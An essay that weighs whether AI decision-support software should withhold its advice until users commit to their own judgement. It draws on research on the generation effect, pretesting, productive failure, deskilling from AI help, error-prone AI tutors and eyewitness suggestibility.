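# Judging before seeing fallible AI advice, and where the analogy with education fails

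## Why trying first helps students, and how the idea reached AI advice

Software that advises people on decisions can show its advice before or after they make their own judgement. Suppose a radiologist reads a chest scan on a workstation with an AI system for finding tumours. One version of the software shows the AI's finding together with the scan. Another version shows the finding only after the radiologist has typed a diagnosis, which the radiologist may then change before signing the report. The diagnosis typed before seeing the advice is the first judgement, and the diagnosis in the signed report is the final judgement. Software that withholds its advice until the user has entered a first judgement follows a judge-first order. Software that shows the advice before the case or together with it follows an advice-first order, and leaves no record of what the user would have concluded unaided.

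People can mishandle AI advice in two ways. Over-reliance is accepting wrong advice, as when the AI marks a tumour that is not there and the radiologist reports it. Under-reliance is rejecting correct advice, as when the radiologist dismisses a correct mark. A software change that reduces one of these errors may increase the other, so a hospital choosing between the two orders has to watch for both.

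Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested both orders in one experiment. They showed people photographs of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a low-carbohydrate one of similar flavour. A simulated AI listed the ingredients and suggested substitutes, with reasons. Some participants saw all of this beside the photograph from the start (advice-first). Others chose on their own, then saw the same suggestions and reasons and could revise their choice (judge-first).

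One argument for the judge-first order comes from education. Students who try a problem before being taught the solution often learn more than students who are taught first. By analogy, a professional who commits to an answer before seeing advice might get more out of the advice. Three findings support the educational half of this argument: the generation effect, the pretesting effect and productive failure. They differ in what the student attempts, what comes after the attempt and how researchers measured success.

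### The generation effect

People remember material they produced themselves better than material they only read. Slamecka and Graf (1978) named this finding in *The Generation Effect*. In earlier comparisons, people who made up their own words could choose ones that came easily to them, and that alone might have explained their better memory. Slamecka and Graf therefore left their subjects almost no choice. Each card gave a word, a rule and the first letter of the answer. Given the word "rapid", the rule "synonym" and the letter "f", nearly everybody says "fast". The comparison group read cards that showed both words.

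In the first experiment, 24 psychology students worked through 100 cards under five rules, including synonyms, opposites and rhymes. Both groups said both words aloud once, so they did the same amount of talking. Immediately afterwards, the students took a recognition test in which they had to pick the word they had encountered from each set of three. Those who had generated the words recognised more of them and were more confident in their choices. The advantage did not depend reliably on the rule, and it made no difference whether a timer set the pace.

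In the fifth experiment, another 24 students went through 66 rhyming pairs five times, with a recall test after each round. On average across the rounds, they recalled 68% of the words they had generated and 61% of the words they had read. This seven-point difference is modest, and it may still overstate the effect. Each student generated some words and read others, and Hirshman and Bjork (1988) later concluded that this kind of design inflates the apparent effect. A student who does both may pay more attention to the generated words, or recall them first and forget some of the others meanwhile. The first experiment does not have this problem because separate groups generated and read the words.

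Researchers had no settled explanation for why generating a word helps people remember it. Slamecka and Graf rejected extra rehearsal as the cause, because the readers had at least as much time to rehearse as the generators. They also doubted that generating a word makes people think harder about its meaning, since rhymes, which require little thought about meaning, produced about as large an effect as synonyms. They saw more promise in the idea that generating a word is already an act of recall, and that recalling something once makes it easier to recall again. Hirshman and Bjork found that no single-factor theory could fit the results across different kinds of recall test.

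The students in these experiments were nearly always right. The median error rate in the first experiment was 6%, and Slamecka and Graf removed the wrong answers before scoring the memory test. No teacher or text gave the students a better answer after they responded. The generation effect is therefore about how well people remember correct answers they produced themselves, and it provides little evidence about what happens when someone gets something wrong and is then corrected.

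### The pretesting effect

Research on failed attempts came later. Behaviourists who favoured "errorless learning" had thought that a wrong answer makes further wrong answers more likely. Kornell, Hays and Bjork (2009), in *Unsuccessful retrieval attempts enhance subsequent learning*, chose materials that made failure almost certain. They asked people about events that never happened, such as the treaty that ended the "Calumet War", or showed them a word like "whale" and asked them to guess the weakly related word the experimenters had chosen, "mammal". They discarded the rare lucky guesses and concluded that people learn an answer better after a failed guess at it than after study alone, which is called the pretesting effect.

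Richland, Kornell and Kao (2009), in *The Pretesting Effect*, looked for the same thing in material closer to a textbook. Their 63 undergraduates read two pages from an essay by Oliver Sacks about a painter who lost his colour vision after a head injury. One group spent two minutes answering five questions about the text (such as the name for total colour-blindness caused by brain damage) before reading it for eight minutes. As the experimenters had hoped, few of these answers (5%) were correct. The comparison group read for the full ten minutes. On the final test, straight after the reading, the pretested group answered 75% of those same questions correctly, against 56% in the comparison group.

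Richland and colleagues excluded every question that a student had already answered correctly on the pretest. If anything, this understates the benefit of pretesting, because it removes the easier questions from the pretested group's score but not from the other group's.

Richland and colleagues tested whether the questions helped only by showing students which sentences to read carefully. They printed the key sentences in italics for both groups, and in another experiment the key words in bold. The gap stayed about as wide. Pretested students scored 71% against the other group's 54% with italics, and 82% against 64% with bold type. In a later version, 158 students took the final test after a week, and the pretested group still led by 55% to 45%.

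The benefit was narrow, though. In the first experiment, the pretested students did no better than the comparison group on the five questions left out of their pretest (50% against 56%, a difference that could be due to chance), and only one of the later experiments showed any sign of a wider benefit. The students better remembered the particular answers they had tried for, missed, and then found in the text. As Grimaldi and Karpicke (2012) describe the research, trying and failing to recall an answer may help a person take it in on the next reading. One explanation is that guessing activates related ideas in memory, often including the right answer, even though the person can't produce it.

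### Productive failure

Productive failure is a teaching design that applies a similar idea to whole concepts. Students attempt a problem they cannot yet solve, and a teacher then teaches them the solution. Manu Kapur, a learning scientist now at ETH Zurich, developed it in classrooms in Singapore. *Productive Failure* (Kapur and Roll, 2023) explains how it works using a problem about three football strikers.

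The students see how many goals each of three strikers scored in each of twenty seasons, and they have to invent a formula that shows which striker is the most consistent. Nobody has taught them the standard deviation, the usual measure of spread. They can't use the mean or the range to tell the strikers apart, because each striker averages exactly 14 goals a season, with a worst season of 9 and a best of 19. The standard deviation is the square root of the average squared distance from the mean. For the figures in the table, it is about 2.4 goals for Dave Backhand, 2.6 for Mike Arwen and 3.4 for Ivan Right, so Backhand is the most consistent.

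Kapur's 2012 study followed 133 ninth-graders, aged 14 and 15, through four 50-minute periods on this topic. The students stayed in their usual classes and all had the same teacher. In the productive-failure condition, they worked on the striker problem for forty minutes without guidance. They came up with six solutions on average, but no group found the standard deviation or any other formula that worked reliably. The teacher then compared their attempts with one another and worked through the standard solution. In the comparison condition, the teacher began with worked examples of the standard solution and the students practised. They tried the striker problem only afterwards, when they already had the formula.

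All the students took a test the next day. Students in the two conditions did about equally well at calculating and interpreting a standard deviation. Those who had tried first did better at explaining why the formula takes the form it does and at repairing flawed alternatives. They also did better on problems about normalisation, a related idea that the lessons had not covered.

An earlier study by Kapur and Bielaczyc (2011), in *Classroom-based Experiments in Productive Failure*, gives a better idea of the size of the difference. It compared two classes at a boys' school, 74 students in all. On questions that required conceptual insight, the class that tried first averaged 6.12 points out of 10, and the class that was taught first averaged 3.01. On calculating a standard deviation, they averaged 8.70 and 8.69. The class taught first had also solved more practice problems and done homework,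 so lack of practice does not explain its lower insight score. But there was only one class in each condition, so a difference between the classes themselves might explain it. Kapur (2014), in *Productive Failure in Learning Math*, addressed this problem with two randomised studies. Both orders again gave students high procedural knowledge, and trying first gave them better understanding and transfer.

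Sinha and Kapur's 2021 meta-analysis pooled 166 comparisons from this literature, with more than 12,000 participants. Kapur and Roll report that students who tried first scored 0.36 standard deviations higher on conceptual understanding and transfer (95% confidence interval 0.20 to 0.51) and did no worse on procedures. A gap of 0.36 means that the average student who tried first scored above roughly 64% of the students in the other group. The gap was as large as 0.58 in studies that followed Kapur's design principles closely. Sinha and Kapur searched mainly for articles that cited the founding papers on productive failure, so they may have missed relevant experiments from other schools of research. About half of the comparisons were quasi-experiments, like the one with the two classes of boys.

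Kapur and Roll argue that a failed attempt helps because it brings to mind what the student already knows and shows where that knowledge falls short. A student who tries the average finds that it is the same for all three strikers. When the teacher then presents the standard deviation, this student can compare it with the failed attempt, and is more likely to notice why the formula squares the distances or divides by the number of seasons. A student who sees the formula without trying the problem first may think these steps are arbitrary. In the 2012 study, students who generated more solutions also learned more. This fits the explanation, but more able students may simply generate more solutions and learn more.

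Kapur and Bielaczyc tested whether students have to invent solutions themselves. In a second experiment, one class invented its own measures of consistency, while another studied and ranked measures that earlier students had invented and the researchers had tidied up into clear examples. Both classes then had the same lesson. The inventors again did better on conceptual insight, scoring 4.77 points to 3.44. In a third experiment, the comparison class had a stronger lesson, in which the teacher explained ten critical features of the concept. The class that tried first kept its lead only on conceptual insight, so better teaching evidently provides some of the benefits of trying first.

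Kapur and Roll stress that not every failure is productive and not every task suits the method. The problem has to allow several approaches, and students need to be able to judge their own attempts, because the teacher gives no feedback during the first phase. The instruction afterwards is essential. They recommend the method for three to five central ideas a semester, since it has no advantage for routine procedures, and they find little evidence on it outside science and mathematics. In the meta-analysis, the results favoured teaching first for children in the second to fifth grades and for general skills not tied to a subject.

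### The case for teaching first

A rival tradition in education research disputes the claim that trying first helps students, not just the limits of that claim. Its main tool is the worked example, a problem with the full solution written out for the student to study. Its researchers have repeatedly found that novices learn more from worked examples than from solving the same problems without guidance. They explain this with cognitive load theory, which starts from the small capacity of working memory, the part of memory that holds what a person is currently thinking about.

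*Problem-solving or Explicit Instruction* (Ashman, Kalyuga and Sweller, 2019) illustrates the theory with animals in a forest. A child can learn the animals' names one at a time. To work out what happens to the hawks when the slugs decline, the child must keep in mind at once that there are fewer slugs, that thrushes eat slugs and that hawks eat thrushes. Cognitive load theorists call the number of things a learner has to hold in mind at once "element interactivity". When it is high, a novice who tries the problem first has no capacity left to learn from the attempt, and brings little of use to the lesson that follows.

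Ashman and colleagues tested this in their own experiments with Australian ten-year-olds, who had to work out which light bulb wastes the least energy. The calculation involves eight interacting elements, about twice what working memory can process at a time. The researchers randomly assigned 64 children to a lesson followed by problems or to the same problems followed by the same lesson. The children who had the lesson first did better on problems of the kind they had practised, but there was no difference on new kinds. The researchers then added a step to the calculation and repeated the experiment with 71 children. This time the children who had the lesson first did better on both kinds of problem.

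Ashman and colleagues also criticise the studies that support trying first. Many changed something besides the order, such as the teacher or the tasks. Others changed only the order, but this led to an odd comparison. In Kapur's 2014 study, students who had just learned the standard method then had to spend a long time solving one problem in several different ways, which few teachers would ask of them. The cleanest design gives one group an example and then a problem, and gives the other group the same two in reverse order. In every such study that Ashman and colleagues cite, the group that saw the example first learned more.

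The two camps may be describing different learners. Element interactivity depends on the person as well as the material, because someone who already knows that hawks depend on slugs handles the food chain as a single item. Trying first could help students who know enough to make progress on the problem, but not those who don't. *When instructional guidance is needed* (2016) proposes the same explanation for an older conflict between the generation effect and the advantage of worked examples. *Exploring factors influencing the effectiveness of explicit instruction first and problem-solving* (Chen and Kalyuga, 2019) likewise treats complexity as one of several factors that may decide which order works better. A difference in what students already know seems the most reasonable explanation of the evidence so far, though Kapur's ninth-graders gained from trying first despite being complete novices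 in the standard deviation. They could, however, draw on averages, graphs and an everyday idea of consistency.

### From the classroom and the clinic to AI advice

None of these experiments involved an adviser who might be mistaken, and their connection to AI advice is less direct than the analogy implies. Buçinca and colleagues, whose meal experiment included a judge-first order, do cite education research, but as evidence about which methods people like. They expected people to dislike the designs that helped them most, and pointed to students who preferred easy, passive lessons and believed they learned more from them, but did better on tests after demanding, active ones. Buçinca and colleagues do not argue that a failed first attempt prepares a person to learn from AI advice, so a manager who cites productive failure to defend a judge-first rule has to make that argument separately.

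The reasoning behind cognitive forcing comes from medicine. Researchers who study diagnostic error have found that doctors who reach a wrong diagnosis very often have the knowledge they need, but settle on an answer too quickly or put the information together badly. Researchers usually explain this with dual-process theory, which distinguishes fast, habitual thinking from slow, deliberate analysis and holds that people rely on the fast kind most of the time. Cognitive forcing is a remedy applied at the moment of decision. In the clinic it may be a checklist, a compulsory pause before the diagnosis (a "diagnostic time-out") or a request to rule out one specific alternative. In work with AI advice, the term covers any design step that makes people think about a case before they can accept advice on it.

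Buçinca and colleagues thought that people seldom examine each AI suggestion on its merits, and instead follow or ignore the system based on a general impression of how good it is. They tried to interrupt this habit in three ways: asking people to decide before seeing the advice, making them wait thirty seconds for it, or hiding it behind a button. They also wanted people to decide first because of anchoring, the pull that a value seen early exerts on a later judgement. Advice cannot anchor a judgement made before it appears.

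The medical literature, as Buçinca and colleagues recount, distinguishes cognitive forcing from "educational strategies", which teach clinicians about common errors in the hope that they will decide better in future. The analogy with education tends to obscure this distinction. A forcing step succeeds if it makes today's diagnosis more accurate, even if the doctor remembers nothing about the case next week. Productive failure is more like the educational strategies because its benefit comes later. Students are expected to get today's answer wrong, and the method is judged by how they do on next week's test. Either approach can lead a designer to show an empty box where the advice would otherwise be, but the evidence needed to show that it works is different.

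### What the analogy assumes

The classroom results count in favour of a judge-first order only if three features of the classroom carry over to work with AI advice.

For trying first to help, the answer that follows has to be correct. The students who failed the questions about colour-blindness found the right answers in the text a few minutes later, and the students who failed to measure consistency had a teacher who knew the standard deviation. In both cases the gain came from comparing a poor answer with one the researchers had made sure was good.

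Success here has to mean that students retain the material later. Richland and colleagues tested their students after the reading or a week later, and Kapur tested his the day after the lessons, when the students no longer had the text or the teacher to help them. The quality of their first attempts did not count towards their scores, and nothing outside the classroom depended on it.

The learner has to give up the first answer when taught. A student who has invented a measure of consistency should see where it falls short and adopt the standard deviation instead. The lesson would fail if the student kept preferring the invented formula or settled on a compromise between the two. People who receive advice often do something similar, which psychologists call egocentric discounting. They give their own opinion more weight, relative to the advice, than its accuracy warrants.

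## Deciding whether the aim is a correct answer now or skill later

A hospital that gives its radiologists an AI system wants correct reports on today's scans. It may also want radiologists who can still read scans well in five years, including when the AI is unavailable or wrong. The classroom experiments are mainly relevant to the second aim.

### Performance and learning

Psychologists use "performance" for how well people do a task while they are practising it, and "learning" for a lasting change in what they know or can do. Soderstrom and Bjork (2015), in *Learning versus performance*, warn that a teacher can observe only performance during a lesson, and that performance is often a poor guide to learning. A test of learning should look for both retention and transfer. Pan and Bjork (2020) define retention as keeping knowledge over weeks, months or years, and transfer as applying it in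 situations unlike the original training.

Performance and learning can move in opposite directions. Bjork (1999) describes training conditions that produce rapid improvement during practice but poor retention or transfer afterwards, and others that slow people down during practice but leave them better prepared. Productive failure is an example of the second kind.

AI help can have the opposite effect. In a study of high-school mathematics by Bastani and colleagues (2025), students with access to generative AI completed more practice exercises than a control group but scored 17% lower on a later test. The study is summarised in *Learning outcomes with GenAI in the classroom* (2025), a review by Kathleen Walker and Mihaela Vorvoreanu of Microsoft. A teacher who looked only at the exercises would conclude that the AI had helped, and would be right if the students' job were to complete exercises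 with the AI always available. Walker and Vorvoreanu likewise distinguish employers, who want productivity, from schools, which want knowledge that lasts.

A retention test measures only a person's own skill, so its result can't predict how accurate their decisions will be when they have advice. That accuracy also depends on how often the advice is right and on what the person does when they disagree with it.

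Suppose two trainees each decide whether 100 scans show a tumour, with advice from an AI that is right on 95 of them. One trainee has learned little and accepts all the advice, so 95 reports are correct. The other has learned more and overrules the AI on ten scans, correcting three of its errors but introducing seven new ones, which leaves 91 correct reports. The more skilled trainee would do better than the other without the AI, but produces fewer correct reports with it. If the AI were less accurate, or the trainee better at telling when to overrule it, the result could easily go the other way.

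### What brief AI use does to unaided work

Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, ran three randomised experiments with 1,222 people recruited online. In the first, everyone worked through twelve fraction problems, and one group had GPT-5 in a sidebar. The researchers had given the AI each problem's solution, so a participant could type "answer?" and get the right number. The researchers then removed the AI without warning, and both groups worked on three more problems alone.

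People who used the AI solved more of the twelve problems than the control group did. On the last three problems, which they did without the AI, they solved 57%, compared with 73% in the control group. They also skipped 20% of those problems, compared with 11% in the control group. Wrong answers carried no penalty, so Liu and colleagues interpret the skipping as a loss of persistence.

Part of that gap may come from how the researchers selected their data. They excluded anyone who had solved fewer than three of the first twelve problems, but a weak participant could solve three by asking the AI. The second experiment fixed this by screening people with a pretest they took without help. Among the 585 people who remained, the gap in correct answers shrank from sixteen points to six (71% against 77%), and the difference in skipping was small enough to be due to chance. In the third experiment,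 on reading comprehension, 168 people remained after exclusions. Those who had used the AI answered 76% of the final questions correctly, against 89% in the control group, and skipped more (8% against 1%).

So a short spell of AI use seems to lower unaided performance, though probably by less than the first experiment suggests. We don't know how long the deficit lasts, because participants did the final problems right after losing access to the AI, and each experiment took about 15 minutes. Liu and colleagues worry that such effects could build up over months of daily use. That is possible, but they didn't follow anyone for that long.

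They also compared having AI with not having it, not judging first with seeing advice first. Their closest evidence on order is a breakdown of how people in the second experiment said they had used the AI. The 61% who mainly asked for answers later solved 65% of the final problems, while those who asked for hints or clarification solved 76%, almost the same as the control group. Participants chose how to use the AI, and Liu and colleagues caution that the pattern may not be causal, so it doesn't establish that people keep their skill by doing their own thinking.

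### Delaying the help instead of removing it

Krzysztof Gajos, a co-author of the meal experiment, and Lena Mamykina had studied learning from AI advice in 2022. *Exploring the Design Space of Cognitive Engagement Techniques with AI-Generated Code* (Kazemitabaar, Huang and colleagues, 2024) reports that in their three experiments on nutrition, people learned more when the AI gave them an explanation without a recommendation, because they had to work out the conclusion themselves. Several later teams have delayed the AI's answer instead of withholding it, with mixed results.

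Akgun and Toker (2025), in *Struggle First, Prompt Later*, report by far the largest benefit from trying first. Their 60 students, from an undergraduate statistics course, already knew the simple form of the chi-square test, which checks whether observed counts differ from expected ones. They were given a problem about password strength in different departments, which needed a more complex form that nobody had taught them. Half could consult ChatGPT immediately, while the others first had to attempt the problem and answer questions about it. On a multiple-choice test at the end of the session, the students who had tried first averaged 91.85 and the rest averaged 78.59.

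That is a difference of about 1.5 standard deviations, more than four times the average that Sinha and Kapur found for productive failure, and a result this large from so few students should be treated with caution. The group that tried first was asked about the same steps that students then had to get from ChatGPT, such as how to calculate expected frequencies, so some of the benefit may have come from knowing what to look for. Averages on this test also vary between classes. A semester later, Akgun and Toker gave the same questions and test to new students, who averaged 85.71. That study compared fixed questions with questions that an AI coach adapted to each student, and found no significant difference. They compared test scores, not the quality of students' solutions to the password problem. They also gave students sample prompts that led through the calculation step by step, and no group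 received deliberately faulty advice. The experiment therefore resembles a classroom one, with ChatGPT as the teacher.

In *Access Timing as Scaffolding* (Rotter, Benazet i Montobbio and Hernández-Leo, 2026), 105 university students read three short texts about social media and self-image and answered questions on each. One group could use a chatbot throughout and another never could. For the third group, a program trained on simulated students decided whether and when to open access, usually opening it after the student had struggled. All the students then played a drawing game to clear their short-term memory and took a test without help.

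The group with timed access averaged 5.11 out of 8, against 4.03 for the group with constant access and 5.25 for the group with none. Delaying the chatbot thus left students about where they would have been without it, probably because they hardly used it. In the timed group, 43% never consulted the chatbot, and students averaged 2.5 requests each, compared with 11 under constant access. While working on the texts, the timed group made about as many mistakes per question as the group with constant access. The comparisons don't separate good chatbot answers from bad ones. Rotter and colleagues also assigned each of the nine sessions to a single condition, so differences between sessions could account for some of the gap.

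In both experiments, students who got delayed help did better than those who got immediate help. The evidence is weaker in the experiment most like work with a fallible adviser. *Hint-Writing with Deferred AI Assistance* (Singh, Brooks and colleagues, 2026) reports a 2023 study of 97 students on a graduate-level data science course. The students saw a piece of faulty code and wrote a hint to help its author fix it. Some wrote the hint alone, and some could request one from GPT-4 at any time. The deferred group followed a true judge-first order, writing a hint before they saw GPT-4's and then revising their own.

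Singh and colleagues deliberately let GPT-4's hints vary in quality and warned students that the hints might be wrong or incomplete. On the researchers' seven-point scale, none of the 25 AI hints got full marks and twelve scored three or lower. Still, the deferred group's final hints scored about one point higher than those of students who worked alone. In 12.5% of their hints, the deferred group identified none of the mistakes in the code, compared with roughly 45% for students working alone and 25% for those with AI on demand. The difference between the two AI groups in identifying mistakes was not statistically significant.

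About 52% of the deferred group improved their hint when they revised it, but about 39% made it worse in some respect, for example by adding irrelevant material or giving away the whole solution. One student deleted a correct fix, possibly because GPT-4 had not mentioned it.

At the end of the four-week course, students took a test of what they had learned. The deferred group averaged 5.67 out of 10, the group working alone 5.70, and the group with AI on demand 4.75. As in Rotter and colleagues' experiment, students with delayed help scored about the same as those with no help, and those with immediate help scored lower. But Singh and colleagues could compare only 55 students, 15 of them in the deferred group, and the differences could be due to chance. The extra step also took time. In the first week, the median student in the deferred group spent 28 minutes on the exercise, compared with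 11 or 12 in the other groups. By the second week, the gap had shrunk to two or three minutes.

Kazemitabaar and colleagues found even less evidence of a benefit. They tried seven ways of making novice programmers engage with AI-written code before they could use it. In the method closest to judging first, the AI asks students what the next step of the program should do and reveals that line of code only after they respond. In a first study of 82 students, those who used this method averaged 58.3 on later coding tasks without AI, compared with 31.5 for those who simply received the code. With only ten or eleven students in each group, the difference was not statistically significant. In a second study, 42 students both used an improved version of the method and simply received the code, and the advantage disappeared (55.0 against 57.6). The method still took almost twice as long. In both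 studies, the researchers tested students within the same session and assumed that the AI's code was correct. The studies could show little about performance with the AI, because it supplied the finished code.

In *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints*, Zhi, Kumar and Lee (2026) measured both the quality of people's work and what they remembered of it. The 393 participants played city councillors deciding whether to accept a company's offer to deal with water pollution it had caused, in return for an end to lawsuits. They had seven documents, some less trustworthy than others, and either ten or thirty minutes to write an essay defending their decision. Each participant could use a chatbot with access to the documents for the first third of the time, the last third, all of it or none of it. When the researchers tested the chatbot themselves, they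 found no case where it misrepresented a document.

With ten minutes, people who had the chatbot from the start wrote better essays, averaging 3.80 points with early access and 3.49 with constant access, against 2.75 for people who had no chatbot. With thirty minutes, people who began alone tended to write better essays. Those who had the chatbot from the start also remembered less about the documents immediately afterwards than those who never had it. Someone with a deadline in ten minutes and no further use for the documents should therefore open the chatbot at once, but someone with half an hour probably should not. Late access only approximates judging first, because nobody had to commit to a decision before the chatbot appeared.

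Delaying AI help plausibly protects learning, but the evidence is thin. Where delay works, it seems mostly to prevent a loss that immediate help would cause. Productive failure offers more than that, since students end up understanding more than they would have from ordinary teaching. Studies of delayed AI help have barely tested retention in Pan and Bjork's sense, over weeks or months. Only Singh and colleagues waited longer than a single session, and they had final test scores for just 15 students with delayed help.

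### Trainees, and experts who have to catch the AI's mistakes

Many workplaces need both accuracy and skill. A trainee radiologist has to help produce correct reports while learning to produce them alone. The education findings largely apply here because learning is an explicit aim, and a senior colleague checks the report before it affects the patient and can explain what the trainee got wrong, much as Kapur's teacher did with the failed formulas.

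Trainees also seem to have the most to lose from immediate help. Walker and Vorvoreanu report that the weakest students suffered most in the mathematics study, and that Lehmann and colleagues (2025) found the same among students learning to program in Python. They advise teachers not to introduce generative AI until students have mastered the basics. But the worked-example research suggests that someone who knows almost nothing about chest scans would do better to study some correctly read ones than to guess first. A first judgement makes more sense once the trainee knows enough to make a serious attempt.

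The classroom studies are about acquiring new knowledge, whereas an experienced radiologist mainly needs to keep what she has. She needs it most when the AI is wrong, because then her own reading is the only safeguard. Catching an AI's mistakes can be hard. In Singh and colleagues' study, students in both AI groups struggled to find mistakes that GPT-4's hint had missed, including trivial ones such as rounding a result when the instructions said not to. The deferred group struggled even though they had written their own hint first.

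An overseer also has to know how far to trust her own reading, and two of the experiments on delayed help measured something close to this. Rotter and colleagues asked students whether they thought each of their test answers was right. Students with timed access judged this correctly for 5.95 of the eight questions on average, compared with 5.17 for those with constant access. Kazemitabaar and colleagues found that students' confidence matched their later results somewhat better when they had to explain each step before seeing the code (a correlation of 0.26) than when they simply received the code (0.16). Both correlations are low, and the difference between them is small for a study of 42 people.

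Direct evidence from medicine is scarce. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) warned of a risk that endoscopists, the doctors who examine the bowel with a camera, lose skill after exposure to AI. Their study was observational and covered several centres, and Liu and colleagues class it with evidence that is largely correlational. Something else may have changed along with the AI, such as the workload or the mix of patients. The finding is a good reason for hospitals to keep measuring how well their doctors do without AI, but a weaker reason to require doctors to judge every case before seeing the AI's advice, since regular sessions without the AI might preserve the same skill.

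### Choosing the outcome before the order

A department considering a judge-first order should first name the outcome it wants to improve, in more specific terms than "better radiologists". The share of final reports that later tests confirm measures accuracy with advice, while the share of scans a trainee reads correctly alone measures skill. Asking staff how much they think they have learned can't replace these measures. In Zhi and colleagues' experiment, people's ratings of their own critical thinking hardly differed between conditions, although their essays and their memory of the documents did.

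The department should then write down when it will measure the outcome and whether the AI will be on. To measure accuracy, it should score the final judgements on ordinary cases with the AI on. To measure a trainee's skill, it should test the trainee on new scans some weeks or months later, with the AI off. To measure an expert's ability to catch errors, it should keep the AI on and include some scans with known diagnoses about which the AI gives wrong advice. A good score on one test doesn't guarantee a good score on another.

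Finally, the department has to decide how much accuracy it will give up now for skill later. If it only wants to get today's reports right, it should give up none, and the learning experiments are irrelevant to the decision. Otherwise, it can compare the errors that requiring a first judgement adds during training with the errors it prevents later. Suppose the requirement lowers the accuracy of final reports by one percentage point over 2,000 training cases, adding 20 errors. If it also raises the trainees' unaided accuracy by four percentage points, and they later read 500 scans without the AI, they will make 20 fewer errors, offsetting the 20 extra errors. An error that a supervisor catches should count for less than one that reaches a patient. The department may be able to avoid the trade-off by having trainees record their first judgements on archived scans with known diagnoses, where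 a wrong answer harms nobody.

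## What a first attempt can do when the advice may be wrong

In productive failure, a teacher who knows the solution shows students where their attempts went wrong. A radiologist who types a first judgement and then sees the AI's mark on the scan gets much less help, because the mark may be wrong and may come without reasons. She may wait months for a biopsy to establish the diagnosis, or never learn the outcome.

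### How much depends on what follows the attempt

According to *Turning Errors into Successes* (2026), when a student gives a wrong answer, skilled human tutors work out what the student has misunderstood, give feedback on that problem, get the student to respond and adapt their teaching to the response. A chatbot that simply supplies the answer takes none of these steps.

A trial in UK classrooms suggests how much the help after a first attempt matters. In *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), students on Eedi, an online maths platform, received help if they got the first question of a unit wrong. Some saw a pre-written hint about their mistake, and others chatted with a human tutor. On their second attempt, 91.2% of the students with a tutor solved the problem, compared with 65.4% of those with a hint. Both groups had already tried and failed, so the first attempt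 can't explain the gap. Students who chatted with LearnLM, a Google model designed for teaching, did about as well as those with human tutors, but experts supervised those sessions.

Making students work for the answer is not enough either. Bastani and colleagues found that mathematics students learned less after practising with unrestricted AI. They also tested a version of GPT-4 that gave hints instead of solutions. According to *Turning Errors into Successes*, the hints removed the loss, but the students learned no more than classmates who practised with a textbook and notes.

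### AI tutors that make mistakes

A tutor can misjudge a student's answer in two ways, which *EduWild* (2026), a study of classroom chatbots, calls a "missed error" and a "false error". A chatbot misses an error when it congratulates a student for writing 7 × 8 = 54, and reports a false error when it rejects a valid proof for differing from the model answer. A student who tries first is exposed to both, because the tutor then has an answer to misjudge. A missed error can leave the student more confident in a mistake, and a false error can lead the student to abandon a correct answer.

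Students' complaints are a poor guide to how often this happens, because a student who believes a false correction has no reason to report it. *WIP* (2025), a work-in-progress paper on an AI tutor for electrical circuits, collected 66 responses about whether the tutor's feedback was useful. Only one reported errors in the feedback. Another student complained that the tutor had marked an answer wrong even though it matched the one the tutor gave as correct, a contradiction the student could see on the screen.

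Even students who notice mistakes may not become much more wary. *Can a Robot Really Care About Me?* (2026) studied how computer science students responded to tutors they took to be human or AI. The students described ten mistakes, five by each kind of tutor, such as misunderstanding a question or marking a correct answer wrong. They thought less of a tutor who made a mistake, but they usually explained the mistake away. One student's AI tutor had accepted an answer that got a piece of code backwards, and the student noticed the error only when the tutor showed some model answers.

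In *How Children Design and Reason about Trustworthy AI Chatbots* (2026), the researchers produced errors on purpose. Children wrote the settings for their own chatbots, and when another AI model rated the settings poorly, the software rewrote the chatbot's replies to be fluent but wrong. Nothing on the screen indicated this to the children. A similar method could show whether children catch more errors if they answer first, but none of these studies was designed to test that. The closest evidence comes from research on eyewitnesses.

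### When a first attempt helps people learn something false

In *Recalling a Witnessed Event Increases Eyewitness Suggestibility*, Chan, Thomas and Bulevich (2009) expected that recalling an event would protect people from false information about it. They showed 36 undergraduates about 40 minutes of the television thriller *24*. Half then answered 24 questions about it, such as what the terrorist had used to knock out a flight attendant. Nobody told them whether their answers were right. The other half played Tetris.

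After about 25 minutes of other tasks, all the students listened to a recap of the episode. It gave eight of the 24 details correctly, left out eight and changed eight. For example, it replaced the terrorist's hypodermic syringe with a chloroform rag. The experimenters did not warn the students that some of the recap was untrue. On the final test, the students had to report what they had seen in the video.

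Participants who had answered the questions before the recap were about 20 percentage points more likely to report the false details. The gap was about the same in a second experiment, with 60 older adults. Psychologists call this effect retrieval-enhanced suggestibility.

In a third experiment, 48 students reported everything they remembered in answer to each question, whether or not they thought it was true. Again, the students who had taken the first test reported more of the false details, by 21 points. But they recalled the correct versions about as often as the others (54% against 52%), so they had mostly learned the false version alongside the true one. Chan and colleagues suggest that the questions drew attention to certain details, which then stood out in the recap. They also found tentative signs that recalling a memory makes it easier to disturb.

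The attention explanation would also fit the pretesting effect. If a failed guess makes people take in the next answer they see, it should do so even if that answer is wrong.

*Testing promotes eyewitness accuracy with a warning* (Thomas, Bulevich and Chan, 2010) found this pattern with 80 students and the same video. Without a warning, students who took the first test did better than those who didn't on details that the recap had given correctly (85% against 73%), but they also reported more of the false details (48% against 30%). They were far more confident in the false details they reported, averaging 92 on a scale from 0 to 100, compared with 58 for the other students.

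The result changed when some students were warned, after the recap, that the experimenters could not vouch for its accuracy and that they should answer only from what they had seen. These students reported about 20% of the false details whether or not they had taken the first test. Where the recap contradicted the video, those who had taken the first test now gave the correct answer more often than those who had not (69% against 58%).

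This is encouraging for a judge-first order, but the warning told students to ignore the recap altogether, which wouldn't be sensible with AI advice that is usually right. Among students who had taken the first test, the warning raised accuracy from 28% to 69% on details the recap had changed, but lowered it from 85% to 77% on details the recap had given correctly. Half of the details in the recap were false, so the warning did much more good than harm. If only one in ten had been false, the same rates would have given 76% accuracy with the warning and 79% without it. These rates are imprecise because each group had only 20 students, but they show why a warning that suits an unreliable source may do harm with a reliable one.

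Asking people to check information themselves has risks too. Arcos, Hausman and Storm (2023), in *The Potential Benefits of Truth Checking as a Learning Activity*, compared checking whether information was true with studying it. Checking took longer and left people more likely to believe false information. The researchers concluded that the drawbacks of checking may tend to outweigh its benefits.

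### How robust the memory effect is

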